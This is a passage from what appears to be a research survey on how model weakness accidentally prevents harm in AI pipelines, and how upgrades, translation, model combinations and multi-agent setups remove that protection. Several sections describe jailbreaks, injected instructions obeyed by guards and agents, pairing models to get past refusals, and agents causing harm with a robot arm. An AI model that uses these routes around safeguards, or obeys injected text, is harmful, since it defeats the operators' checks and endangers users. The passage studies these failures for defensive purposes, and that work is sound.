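Open-Sora is the most informative of the four because it had no safety filter. GPT-4 rated its videos unsafe for 95.9% of violent prompts and 49.2% of explicit sexual prompts, but for only 19.7% of prompts that hinted at sex. A filter cannot explain the drop between explicit prompts and hints. GPT-4 probably did not miss the innuendo either, because the volunteers' ratings fell similarly, from 49.8% to 24.1%. Miao and colleagues concluded that Open-Sora did not recognize the hints.

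Three of the four video generators rarely produced videos whose frames are harmless individually but harmful in sequence, because they could not animate the change that made the sequence harmful. They produced unsafe videos for 2.7% to 10.1% of these prompts, while Pika, the best of the four at continuous movement and transformation, did so for 81.3%. All four also had trouble depicting discrimination, which takes more than a single clear action to show.

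Miao and colleagues predicted that risks would rise as generators improved. Their averages do not show a simple relationship between the two. The four models produced unsafe videos between 39.7% and 53.9% of the time, and differences in their filters make them harder to compare. The evidence that incompetence protects against harm is limited to a few categories. Miao and colleagues also did not pair the harmful prompts with equally difficult harmless ones.

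Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how quality relates to safety more directly in *SafeGen-Bench*. Each of their 392 test cases combines a starting picture with a text instruction. In many cases, the two are harmful only in combination. GPT-4o rated how unsafe each video was, and another model rated its quality by how well it matched the instruction. In the table, higher numbers mean less safe videos or better quality, depending on the score.

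| Video generator | Average unsafety | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX (open) | 44.5 | 66.8 |
| Open-Sora-Plan (open) | 33.6 | 63.2 |
| I2VGen-XL (open) | 31.0 | 50.1 |
| Kling V1.0 (commercial) | 24.7 | 59.8 |
| Gen-3 Turbo (commercial) | 17.1 | 46.9 |

Within each group, open and commercial, the better generator is always the more dangerous one. Ma and colleagues call this a trade-off between safety and quality. They believe Gen-3 Turbo's low unsafety score is partly due to its limited ability to follow instructions, and they show it failing to make a coherent video from a harmless request for a woman dancing.

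But the trade-off is partly built into the measurements. The quality score measures whether the video shows what the instruction described, and the instructions in this test lead to harm. A generator that leaves out the harmful action, for whatever reason, will tend to score low on both quality and unsafety. The commercial generators also had their own filters switched on. And the pattern does not hold consistently within categories: on sexual content, I2VGen-XL was more unsafe than CogVideoX (45.2 against 34.3) despite far lower quality (48.9 against 80.4). A fairer test would measure quality on harmless instructions of similar difficulty. The generators date from around 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current products.

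Ma and colleagues also translated some prompts into Chinese. For self-harm prompts, CogVideoX's unsafety score fell from 70.8 to 32.0 and its quality score from 70.0 to 60.6. For misinformation prompts, unsafety fell from 30.6 to 1.3 and quality from 53.8 to 21.3. These results resemble Stable Diffusion's scores of zero on Chinese prompts.

Open-Sora-Plan, by contrast, seems to have understood the Chinese, since its unsafety score on the self-harm prompts hardly changed, rising from 36.4 to 37.7. The text guard's success rate fell from 35% to 9%. Translation therefore protected people from a generator that could not read Chinese, but it exposed them to Open-Sora-Plan's output because the guard understood Chinese less well than the generator did.

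When an accidental protection of this kind disappears, there may be little else to prevent harm. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes methods for safeguarding video generators as far less developed than those for language models.

### Prompt rewriters as accidental filters

A prompt rewriter can remove harmful meaning even when its only task is to improve the picture. Insults and swear words convey little about what a scene looks like, so a visual description tends to leave them out. The language model may also have learned in training to avoid offensive text, and this still affects its output when another company uses it to describe pictures.

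Li and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-5.4 as the rewriter. They adapted the official rewriting instructions for the image generator FLUX.2-dev, which ask for the visual content to be preserved, and applied them to 120 prompts from each of five collections of harmful requests. Between them, two text classifiers had flagged every original prompt, but they flagged an average of 42.7% of the rewritten ones. The rate ranged from 20.8% for a collection drawn partly from 4chan to 66.7% for a collection of explicit requests.

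This protection is only partly accidental. OpenAI trains its models to avoid harmful content, and the experiment does not separate the effects of that training from the ordinary loss of meaning in a paraphrase. The difference may not matter much to operators. An operator who chose the rewriter for its vivid descriptions never asked for the protection and would have no reason to check whether it remains after switching to a more faithful model.

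Leng and colleagues found a similar effect by chance. They suspected that multimodal models made requests worse by embellishing them before drawing, so they asked three of the models to rephrase the long sentences. The wording's average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.368 to 0.247 with Bagel, 0.210 with Janus and 0.117 with Janus Pro. Yet Janus Pro, which wrote the mildest text, had drawn the most harmful pictures from the original sentences. A model's mild paraphrase is evidently a poor guide to what it will draw from the original prompt.

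A rewriter is much less effective when the user asks for particular words to appear in the picture, such as on a poster or a shop sign, because it has to copy those words exactly. Li and colleagues found that when the harmful content was in the text to be drawn, rewriting reduced the share of prompts flagged as harmful only from 98.3% to 87.5%. The drop was almost bound to be small, since the classifiers read the whole prompt, including the copied words.

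More seriously, image generators asked to put words on a sign can also draw what the words describe, when they are supposed only to reproduce the text. In one harmless example, a prompt for a bus station sign with a phrase about a brown leather suitcase also produced a suitcase in the station. Li and colleagues tried to trigger this effect with 60 harmless objects, styles and settings, making six attempts at each. At least one attempt worked for 71.7% of them with the open model LongCat, and for 98.3% with the commercial generators GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-2.

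Harmful words can spread into the scene in the same way. After the prompts were rewritten, four open generators produced unsafe pictures for 52.5% of the prompts that asked for harmful text in the picture, compared with 34.5% of the ordinary harmful prompts. Li and colleagues did not report how many unsafe pictures the same generators would have produced from the original prompts, so these figures do not show how many the rewriter prevented.

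The two commercial generators reproduced the requested words most accurately, and their pictures were also the most likely to be affected by what the words meant. Among the four open models the relationship was roughly the reverse, so skill at lettering does not explain the problem by itself. But the risk does depend on the ability to write legibly, which is fairly recent. Li and colleagues excluded five other open models from the main study because the models' writing was not legible enough, and nobody would have asked such models for a sign with a sentence on it.

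In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a rewriter designed for safety examines both the prompt and the picture it produced, and changes the prompt only if the picture is unsafe. Because it checks the picture, it could in principle notice harm that came from words on a sign, which a text-only rewriter cannot do.

### Voice: what transcription loses

Voice assistants differ in how speech reaches the language model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes transcribing systems, in which a speech recogniser writes down what the user said and a text-only language model answers. Transcription discards tone, accent and emotion and adds the recogniser's mistakes. Direct systems process a representation of the sound instead of a transcript. Many current models combine sound and text.

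Voice systems can stop an attack by accident, whether they process speech directly or transcribe it first. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a speech synthesiser to read aloud established attacks on text models. The attacks succeeded 42.7% of the time as text, but only 9.1% of the time against direct voice models. Some were too long, because the speech encoder in certain models accepts no more than 30 seconds of sound. The transcribing system tested remained vulnerable to most of the attacks, although one type relied on strings of characters that were not preserved when spoken and transcribed.

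A 30-second limit is a very clear case of accidental protection, and a developer who extended it to allow longer conversations would remove that protection. The limit did nothing against short, direct requests. Chen and colleagues found that plain harmful requests generally succeeded more often when spoken than when typed.

Later studies disagree about whether speech is riskier than text. In *RedVox* (2026), speech was the most vulnerable form of input, with harmful response rates of 10% to 44%, and open models generally did better with text. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that models refuse harmful requests about as often in speech as in text. The two benchmarks use different models and requests, but neither suggests that difficulty with speech makes voice systems safer overall.

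*RedVox* also found that almost all the systems it tested behaved worse when the request was not in English, whereas Stable Diffusion had produced no harmful pictures from requests in a foreign language. The likely reason for the difference is that the voice models understand the other languages well enough to answer, but their safety training covers English better. A model can therefore be more dangerous when it partly understands a language than when it doesn't understand it at all.

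In voice systems, poor understanding can also cause harm directly. *VoxSafeBench* includes requests that are worded innocently but in which the speaker's voice or background sound reveals a danger. Leading models could usually identify the warning sign when asked about it, and they responded appropriately when someone put it into words, but when it was only audible they often answered as if nothing were wrong. A system that works only from a transcript would not receive the warning at all. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), two versions of the speech recogniser Whisper made noticeably more errors on speech about self-harm than on most other unsafe speech. Such errors might garble a harmful request, but they might equally hide a user's distress from a guard that reads the transcript.

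An operator cannot tell from the design alone which of these protections a product has. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared each direct voice model with a transcribing system built around the same language model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its transcribing counterpart, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own.

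## Why do tests of single models miss these protections and their loss?

An operator who cannot tell from a pipeline's design which accidental protections it has may also miss them when testing each model separately. Such tests usually record whether a model did harm, but not why it didn't. They also use inputs chosen in advance, whereas a model in a pipeline gets its inputs from other models.

### When weakness scores as safety

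*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps. Its safety score is 1 minus the average share of each task that the agent completed. The benchmark records refusals separately from this score, so an agent that refuses and an agent that tries but makes no progress both score close to 1.

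Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, 0.89. It answered only 30.4% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while the much stronger o3-mini answered 77.2% correctly and scored 0.77 on AgentHarm. Llama came second from last on a benchmark of resistance to injected instructions. Either inability or frequent refusals could explain these results, and the AgentHarm score would be the same in both cases. But weak models don't always score well on AgentHarm, since Mistral-Nemo did even worse than Llama on GPQA and scored 0.35.

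### Fixed tests and changing inputs

The theory of what happens when one model in a system improves comes from ordinary machine learning, with no attackers in it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, treat a system as a graph. Each model is a node, and an arrow runs from model v to model w if w uses v's output. Write f_v(x) for v's output on an example x. Then the output of w is

f_w(x) = w(x_w, f_v(x))

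where x_w is the part of the example that w receives directly. Each model has a fixed test set and a test loss ℓ, a measure of error for which lower is better. The examples in w's test set never change, but f_v(x) can change whenever someone replaces v. The score that w earned with the old v may then no longer apply.

Suppose a developer replaces v with v′ and retrains w on the new inputs, which gives w′. The replacement is a self-defeating improvement if, for at least one downstream model w,

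ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v) and yet ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w)

The upstream model does at least as well on its own test, but the downstream model does worse on its own, even after retraining.

To explain how this can happen, Wu and colleagues compare w with w*, the best downstream model anyone could build. Let w† be the best possible model that has to work with v's outputs, and w†_H the best one of the type the developer has chosen to train. If L is the expected loss, then

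L(w) − L(w*) = [L(w†) − L(w*)] + [L(w†_H) − L(w†)] + [L(w) − L(w†_H)]

The first bracket is the upstream error, which grows when v's outputs lose something w needs. A model might get better at separating cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which would ruin a downstream model that identifies breeds. The second is the approximation error, which grows when w is too simple to use the better outputs. For example, w may only be able to separate two classes with a straight line when the more accurate data need a curve. The third is the estimation error, which grows when a suitable w exists but the developer has too little training data to find it.

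Upstream models' mistakes can even be useful. Wu and colleagues construct a case in which two upstream models make complementary errors, so that the downstream model gets every answer right. When one upstream model stops making errors, the downstream model loses information it relied on and starts to fail.

### The car and pedestrian detectors

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a system that a self-driving car might use. One model estimates distances by comparing images from two cameras, and other models use its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. Changing the first model's training objective cut its test error from 1.28 to 1.21. The table shows the 3D average precision of two detector designs after the change, where higher is better.

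| Detector | Original distance model | Improved distance model | Perfect distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The improved model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that. Most cars are relatively far away, so this upstream error gave the car detectors worse information at the distances that mattered most.

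The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the estimates had improved. But the training data also included more distant pedestrians, whose shapes had probably become noisier. When the researchers removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, both detectors did better with the improved distance model than with the original, so they had previously failed to use the better information.

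Most of the drops are about one point, and the experiment tested only one system, so it shows that self-defeating improvements occur but not how often. Perfect distances greatly improved every detector. The drops came from distance estimates that were better on average but worse where another model's performance depended on them.

The evidence for something similar in pipelines of language models is weaker. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a retail-service agent whose router, the component that picks the next tool, caused the most failures. Adding corrected examples to the router's prompt made the whole agent worse with two of three base models. They suggest that later components had adapted to the router's usual mistakes, but their evidence is a correlation across three models. Giving the router a better model made almost no difference.

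### From error to harm

Wu and colleagues studied accuracy, although they ended by asking whether a fairer upstream model could make downstream models less fair. Applying their definition to safety is an extension of their work. Let H be the pipeline's rate of harm. An upgrade from v to v′ is self-defeating for safety if

ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v) and yet H(v′) > H(v)

A component can make the pipeline more harmful by getting better at its task. For example, a text encoder that starts to understand hateful allusions can score higher on its own test, because the test measures how well it conveys what the user meant and doesn't measure harm.

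The loss of an accidental protection is harder to notice than the failure in the driving system. There, the detectors' own scores fell, so retesting them would have revealed the problem. When a better encoder conveys a harmful request and the generator draws it, both components are doing their jobs, so both pass their tests. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that accidents can occur even when every component meets its specification, which safety engineers have long known.

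A guard's score can also become outdated even if the guard hasn't changed. In the invented image service example, the subtler pictures that came with the better encoder could raise the checker's overall miss rate from 20% to 35%, but a retest on the old pictures would still give 20%.

A component may also score better on its own test without improving the pipeline. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined a gateway from their own research group that screens an agent's tool calls for injected instructions. Replacing the classifier that judges borderline inputs with a much stronger one barely changed the gateway's decisions, because the surrounding rules gave any classifier in that position little influence. By judging prompts harmless, the classifier could release only 152 of 25,000 test prompts, all of which were attacks.

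### An attacker is not a test set

The analogy with Wu and colleagues' theory fails in one important respect: their test sets stay the same after an upgrade, but an attacker can try something else. Let h(a, v) be the rate of harm from attack a when the pipeline contains component v. Against an attacker who picks the most effective attack available, the rate of harm is

H(v) = max over a of h(a, v)

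A tester who repeats an old attack a₀ after the upgrade measures h(a₀, v′), which cannot exceed H(v′) and may be far lower.

Suppose a blunt attack succeeds 2% of the time, and a subtle one succeeds only 1% of the time because the component rarely understands it. An upgrade then raises the subtle attack's success rate to 30% and leaves the blunt attack's unchanged. A tester who repeats only the blunt attack will see no change, although a well-informed attacker, who picks whichever attack works better, is now fifteen times as likely to succeed.

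Nor does an attacker have to stay within the pipeline that an operator built and tested.

### Two models, each safe alone

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether someone could do more harm with two separately released models than with either one alone. In the published version (2025), they call a model safe with respect to a harmful task if it fails to accomplish that task by itself. They chose this definition because it reflects how developers test models. It counts a model as safe whether the model refuses the task or is unable to do it.

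One task was to write working code that contained a deliberate security flaw. There were 300 cases, and GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models tested, succeeded in none of them. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, succeeded in 2.0%. Used together, the two models succeeded in 42.7%. Dividing the task into parts does not explain the increase, because Llama succeeded in only 3.3% of cases when it did all the parts itself.

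Claude nearly always refused to write flawed code. Llama usually answered but often could not write code that worked. Claude's safety therefore came from a designed safeguard, while Llama's was largely an accidental protection. When the two were combined, Claude supplied the skill that the more willing Llama lacked, and Llama's protection disappeared. Claude's safeguard could still work exactly as intended, because Claude never had to produce anything harmful.

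Jones and colleagues propose treating safety as a property of the whole ecosystem of models. They argue that if a model counted as safe only when it always refused to produce harmful output, a simple spell-checker would be unsafe, while a frontier model could count as safe even if it enabled serious harm in combination with an open model. Assessing the whole ecosystem would be hard for a single operator, who can test the models in one pipeline but not every model an attacker might add.

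Jones and colleagues also found that the combinations became more dangerous as either model improved. The table shows the share of cases in which each open model succeeded, alone and paired with each of three Claude models, ordered from least to most capable.

| Open model | Alone | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Sonnet | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |
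| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% |

The trend is uneven. Four of the five open models did best with Opus, but replacing Haiku with Opus never added as much as eight percentage points. Differences between the open models were much larger, and larger models did not always do better. Llama 2 13B did worse than the 7B version, and Mixtral did worse than the smaller Mistral 7B.

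These figures are out of date, since all the models date from 2023 and 2024. Jones and colleagues also did not try every way of getting past Claude's refusals, so an attacker may not have needed a second model. But later work supports the basic finding. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that access to a safeguarded frontier model could close about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model, and that the effect grew with the frontier model's capability.

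### The same model in different pipelines

The rate of harm can depend on how an operator arranges the pipeline, even when the pipeline uses only one model. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 harmful browser tasks, first as a single agent and then in teams made up only of GPT-4o. They also gave each arrangement 42 harmless tasks.

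| Arrangement | Refused while planning | Completed the harmful task | Completed the harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 10% | 92.9% |
| Planner and one executor | 94% | 5% | 83.3% |
| Planner and two specialists | 40% | 38% | 95.2% |
| Four agents without a planner | 78% | 7% | 81.0% |

A test of GPT-4o alone would have given a rate of 10%, twice one team's rate and about a quarter of another's. Hagag and colleagues think the specialists did more harm because each saw only a fragment of the task and could not recognise its purpose. If so, the arrangement weakened a designed safeguard, the model's refusals, rather than an accidental protection. Stronger safety training helped a great deal. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement.

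Inability probably mattered more in the desktop tests. GPT-4o on its own took harmful actions in ten of 44 harmful tasks but finished only two. It also completed 2% of the harmless tasks, although many of these were harder than the harmful ones.

### Can anyone certify the parts separately?

Components can also become unsafe together without an attacker. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. One update might add Bob to a list of authorised people, and another might add a bank account that authorised people can use. Together, the updates give Bob access to the account, although neither does so alone.

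The researchers selected pairs of updates that were each safe on their own and left the agent as useful as before, then applied both. In simulated banking tasks, 22 of 157 pairs (14%) caused a safety failure. On a broader benchmark, 19 of 1,243 pairs (1.5%) did, so the rate depends heavily on the tasks. The researchers also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together even though each update and each pair was safe. Testing every combination of three updates takes eight configurations, and each further update doubles that number.

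Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point with a very small example. One agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and a forbidden capability requires both, so the agents can reach it together but not alone. Spera, who has a provisional patent on a related checking method, acknowledges that the mathematics is not new. In the experiment with Claude and Llama, skill and willingness corresponded to u₁ and u₂.

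*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) goes further and proves that no certificate for individual agents can be perfect, meaning that a system is safe exactly when all its agents have one. Suppose agents α₁ and α₂ can each work with β₁ or β₂, and the pairs (α₁, β₂) and (α₂, β₁) are safe. Under a perfect certificate, all four agents would have to be certified, so α₁ and β₁ would also have to be safe together, but they are not.

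A stricter certifier could avoid the contradiction by refusing to certify α₁, but it would then also rule out α₁'s safe pairing with β₂. An operator who followed such a strict rule would have to reject any component that could do harm alongside some other component, including many that are safe in the operator's own pipeline.

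## Does a more capable component make the whole pipeline less safe?

A more capable component makes a pipeline less safe when its ability to carry out harmful requests grows faster than its tendency to refuse them. Some upgrades have made pipelines less safe and others have made them safer, partly because one upgrade can change several things.

### What an upgrade can change

An upgrade can change how well a component understands its input, how skilfully it carries out what it has understood, and how willing it is to comply. For an executor, these combine like the stages of a pipeline. Let u be the chance that the executor understands a harmful request, w the chance that it then tries to comply, and s the chance that the attempt succeeds. Then:

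P(harm) = u × w × s

Suppose an executor understands half the harmful requests that reach it, attempts 80% of those and succeeds in 25% of its attempts. Each harmful request then has a 10% chance of causing harm. If a new version understands 90% of the requests, still attempts 80% of those and succeeds in 75% of its attempts, the chance rises to 54%. To bring it back to 10%, the developer would have to get the new version to attempt only about 15% of the harmful requests it understands.

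The same changes mostly have the opposite effect in a guard.

| What increases | Effect in an executor | Effect in a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | More harm if the executor complies, less if it recognises the danger and refuses | Less harm, because the guard catches more disguised requests |
| Skill | More harm, because more attempts succeed | Less harm, because the guard checks long or complicated material more reliably |
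| Willingness to comply | More harm | More harm if the guard obeys instructions in the material it is checking |

A guard could realistically obey the text it is supposed to judge. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort documents by relevance. Like guards, they judge text written by strangers, and obeying an injected instruction about the ranking takes hardly any skill. In the Gemma 3 family, attacks succeeded more often as the models got larger, almost without exception. Larger Qwen 3 models also tended to be more vulnerable, though the trend had plateaus and reversals.

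*Silent Egress* (2026) argues that several kinds of progress could make agents more vulnerable. A model that uses tools reliably is more likely to make the tool call an attacker wants, one that follows instructions closely may follow injected ones too, and one that reasons well can complete attacks with more steps. The paper did not measure this effect, since its results come from one small model. Better reasoning might also help a model notice that someone is misleading it.

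### One model, more reasoning

Two models usually differ in size, age and safety training, which makes it hard to tell which difference caused a change in safety. Using the same model and changing only how much it reasons before acting avoids most of that problem.

In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), Sun and Zhang did this with GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a robot arm through the coding agent Codex. The agent looked at the scene through a camera, wrote a program to move the arm and ran it. Most of the testing took place in a simulator. The 36 tasks fall into three groups:

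- In 17, an honest user asks for something that is dangerous in that particular scene, such as turning on a switch that powers a soldering iron resting on a wooden desk.
- In eight, a malicious user asks for something forbidden, such as an offensive drawing.
- In 11, the user is honest but an email, a software update or the robot's driver contains a malicious instruction.

Human annotators watched each run and decided whether the agent had caused the unsafe outcome, had refused or asked for confirmation, or had tried and failed. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Sun and Zhang report.

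| Reasoning effort | Honest user, dangerous scene | Malicious user | Injected instruction | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 of 17 | 4 of 8 | 10 of 11 | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| Medium | 13 of 17 | 5 of 8 | 9 of 11 | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| High | 16 of 17 | 7 of 7 | 10 of 11 | 33 of 35 (94%) |

The agent never refused or asked for confirmation, so the ten harmless outcomes at low effort and the two at high effort were all failed attempts. All the safety in this test was therefore accidental, and extra reasoning removed most of it. Extra reasoning could also have helped the agent notice the danger in the first group of tasks, but the agent caused harm in more of them at high effort.

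Extra effort made no clear difference to the injection attacks, which nearly always succeeded even at low effort. Some attacks counted as successful as soon as the agent changed a setting in a configuration file, before the arm had moved, so clumsiness with the arm offered no protection against them.

With samples this small, the true success rate has an approximate 95% range of 56–84% at low effort and 81–98% at high effort. These ranges barely overlap, so effort probably did matter, but the real difference could be much smaller or larger than 22 percentage points. The low-effort and medium-effort results differ by only one task. One malicious request also seems to be missing from the high-effort results, and counting it as a failed attempt would lower the high-effort success rate from 94% to 92%.

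Two other models provide weaker evidence. GPT-6 Sol, which Sun and Zhang treat as the more capable, caused harm in 91% of tasks and GPT-6.1 Terra in 80%, a difference of only four tasks.

Sun and Zhang also tried five tasks on a real robot arm, once each, and GPT-6 Astra caused harm in all of them. It rubbed a bare memory module with a wet tissue, poured water over another and drew three offensive images on a whiteboard. According to Sun and Zhang, earlier robot controllers that learned from demonstrations could not have produced such drawings. This inability accidentally protected the operators of those robots from that kind of harm.

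Reasoning ability can also make a model more likely to comply with encoded requests. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found this in *Three Minds, One Legend* by comparing one model with its reasoning mode on and off.

### Hidden purposes and long tasks

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined how agents respond when a request's purpose is hidden or the request requires many steps. The researchers wrote 375 harmful tasks with three levels of concealment and three lengths, plus 60 harmless tasks of the same lengths. Agents worked in a simulated environment with 53 tools. In one version of the test they chose their own tools, and in the other the researchers supplied the right tool for each step.

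| Model | Refused when choosing its own tools | Refused when given the tools | Average share of harmful steps carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 91.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 74.4% | 93.9% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.5% | 63.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 78.1% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 27.2% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 40.0% | 78.9% |

The two large Qwen models are the same size, but their developer trained one to reason at length before answering. That version refused about a third as often as the other and carried out nearly three times the share of harmful steps. Ma and colleagues suspect that training for complex planning damaged the earlier safety training. If so, the upgrade made the model more willing to carry out harmful steps as well as more skilled. But the much smaller Qwen3-32B did even more harm, so a weaker model was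 not necessarily safer.

Refusals became rarer as requests hid their purpose better, for nearly every model and task length. A simple lack of understanding does not seem to be the cause. When asked beforehand whether the harmful tasks could do harm, the models put the probability above 99%, yet they often carried out the tasks when nobody asked. Better understanding therefore doesn't necessarily make an executor refuse.

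Task length had no consistent effect, though some agents, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused the longest tasks more often than the shortest. Ma and colleagues call this the "Complexity Paradox" and explain that the agent can't plan the task, so its failure looks like a refusal. If they are right, the protection would be accidental, and calling it a refusal would be misleading.

Their other results cast doubt on this explanation. If inability had produced many of the apparent refusals, supplying the right tools should have reduced them, but refusals increased for all eight models tested. When DeepSeek-V3.1 chose its own tools, it appeared to refuse only 3.3% of the harmless tasks, even though a third of the harmless tasks were as long as the longest harmful ones. Inability may still explain some cases, but a longer harmful task may also give an agent more clues about its purpose.

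### Agents that do better work

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) compared agents' performance at their jobs with the harm they did under attack. It tested five teams of agents, with jobs such as planning trips, writing financial articles and producing software. One member of each team was secretly hostile and tried to persuade the others to take one of 238 harmful actions. Every agent took a turn in the hostile role, and an attack counted as successful if any of them achieved the action in that role.

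Attacks succeeded 67.6% of the time with Llama 8B and 81.7% with Llama 70B. The rate was 62.4% with GPT-4o mini and 75.5% with GPT-4.1. A language model also rated the plans, articles and code the teams produced in ordinary work. Across the eight models tested, those whose work was rated higher tended to do more harm under attack.

The design exaggerates how much the victims' capability affects attack success, because the hostile agent ran on the same model as its teammates and a stronger model may be a more persuasive attacker. Two further experiments avoid this problem by using a fixed malicious instruction instead of a hostile agent. When the instruction was part of the user's request, attacks succeeded 52.0% of the time with Llama 8B and 64.1% with Llama 70B, nearly as large a gap as before. When it came from a tool's output, the rates differed little, at 27.5% and 30.9%.

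Qwen3 is the main exception. The hostile agent's attacks on it succeeded 40.1% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, and Nöther and colleagues suggest that its ability to reason made it harder to manipulate. In travel planning, however, attacks on it succeeded 94.6% of the time, the highest rate of all, so more reasoning seems to have helped in only some jobs.

### Better planners, safer and more dangerous at once

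A study of robot planning shows that whether an upgrade looks safe can depend on the score used. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models tasks that could be completed in either a dangerous or a safe way. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife with a child nearby. Leaving it on the table endangers the child, but shutting it in a drawer is safe. The models received a formal description of the scene and the possible actions, but nobody told them which actions were dangerous. Software then checked each plan.

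A plan is feasible if it reaches the goal. The safety score S is the share of tasks for which a model produces a plan that is feasible and free of danger. An infeasible plan therefore counts as not safe, just like a plan that leaves the knife within the child's reach. If the metric were a count of successful attacks, the infeasible plan would count as harmless, because nothing bad happened.

To separate planning from caution, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a plan avoids danger whether or not it would work. They did this by pretending that each action's requirements were met and checking whether any action caused harm. Call this share A, for safety awareness, and let F be the share of feasible plans. Across all 23 models, they found that

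S ≈ F × A

The share of tasks that end in a dangerous but workable plan is whatever remains of F:

D = F − S ≈ F × (1 − A)

Better planning raises both S and D unless awareness rises too. The last two columns of the table are estimates from these formulas for 1,044 of the harder tasks.

| Model | Feasible plans (F) | Safety awareness (A) | Safe plans (S) | Dangerous plans (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
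| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 27% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp Thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56% | 43% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81% | 19% |

The study scores the largest Llama model as far safer than the smallest because it produces many more safe plans. But the largest model also produces many more dangerous plans. The smallest produces almost none, because its plans almost never work.

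Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in feasible plans but only 4.5 points in safety awareness. Planning skill therefore grew about six times as fast as safety awareness. The 95% range for this ratio is wide, but even at the end most favourable to safety, awareness grew only about a third as fast as planning.

Three comparisons within model families support the same account. Turning on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's thinking mode raised the share of feasible plans by 47.8 points and the share of safe plans by 37.4, so the share of dangerous plans rose by about ten points. Two Qwen3 models planned worse in their thinking versions. Their shares of feasible plans fell by 9.2 and 21.8 points, and their shares of safe plans fell by 4.9 and 12.5. As a result, their shares of dangerous plans also fell, by about four and nine points.

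A more skilled planner isn't necessarily more dangerous. GPT-5 planned as well as DeepSeek's thinking model but produced fewer than half as many dangerous plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro also had awareness scores above 70%. Neither being commercial nor being a reasoning model was enough for a high score, since the commercial models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 scored 50.3% and 54.5%, and the open reasoning models stayed below 57%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training explains the difference, but the developers do not publish enough detail to confirm it.

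These tasks have no attacker, so they test whether a planner notices hazards, not whether it resists manipulation. The awareness score could also be too high for a weak model, because a garbled plan that never involves the knife avoids danger by accident. This is less of a concern because Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the score every time.

### Stronger models that resist

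Other studies have found that stronger models do much less harm. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, tested agents that handle email, calendars and files, using a well-known type of injected instruction. Instead of recording only whether an attack succeeded, he graded the worst action the agent took in each run:

| Level | Worst outcome of the run |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harmful effect |
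| 1 | A control blocked the harmful action |
| 2 | A reversible action that affected only the user |
| 3 | An irreversible action that affected only the user |
| 4 | An effect on another person, an outside address or shared data |
| 5 | Someone gained access or other privileges |
| 6 | A chain of harmful actions of increasing severity |

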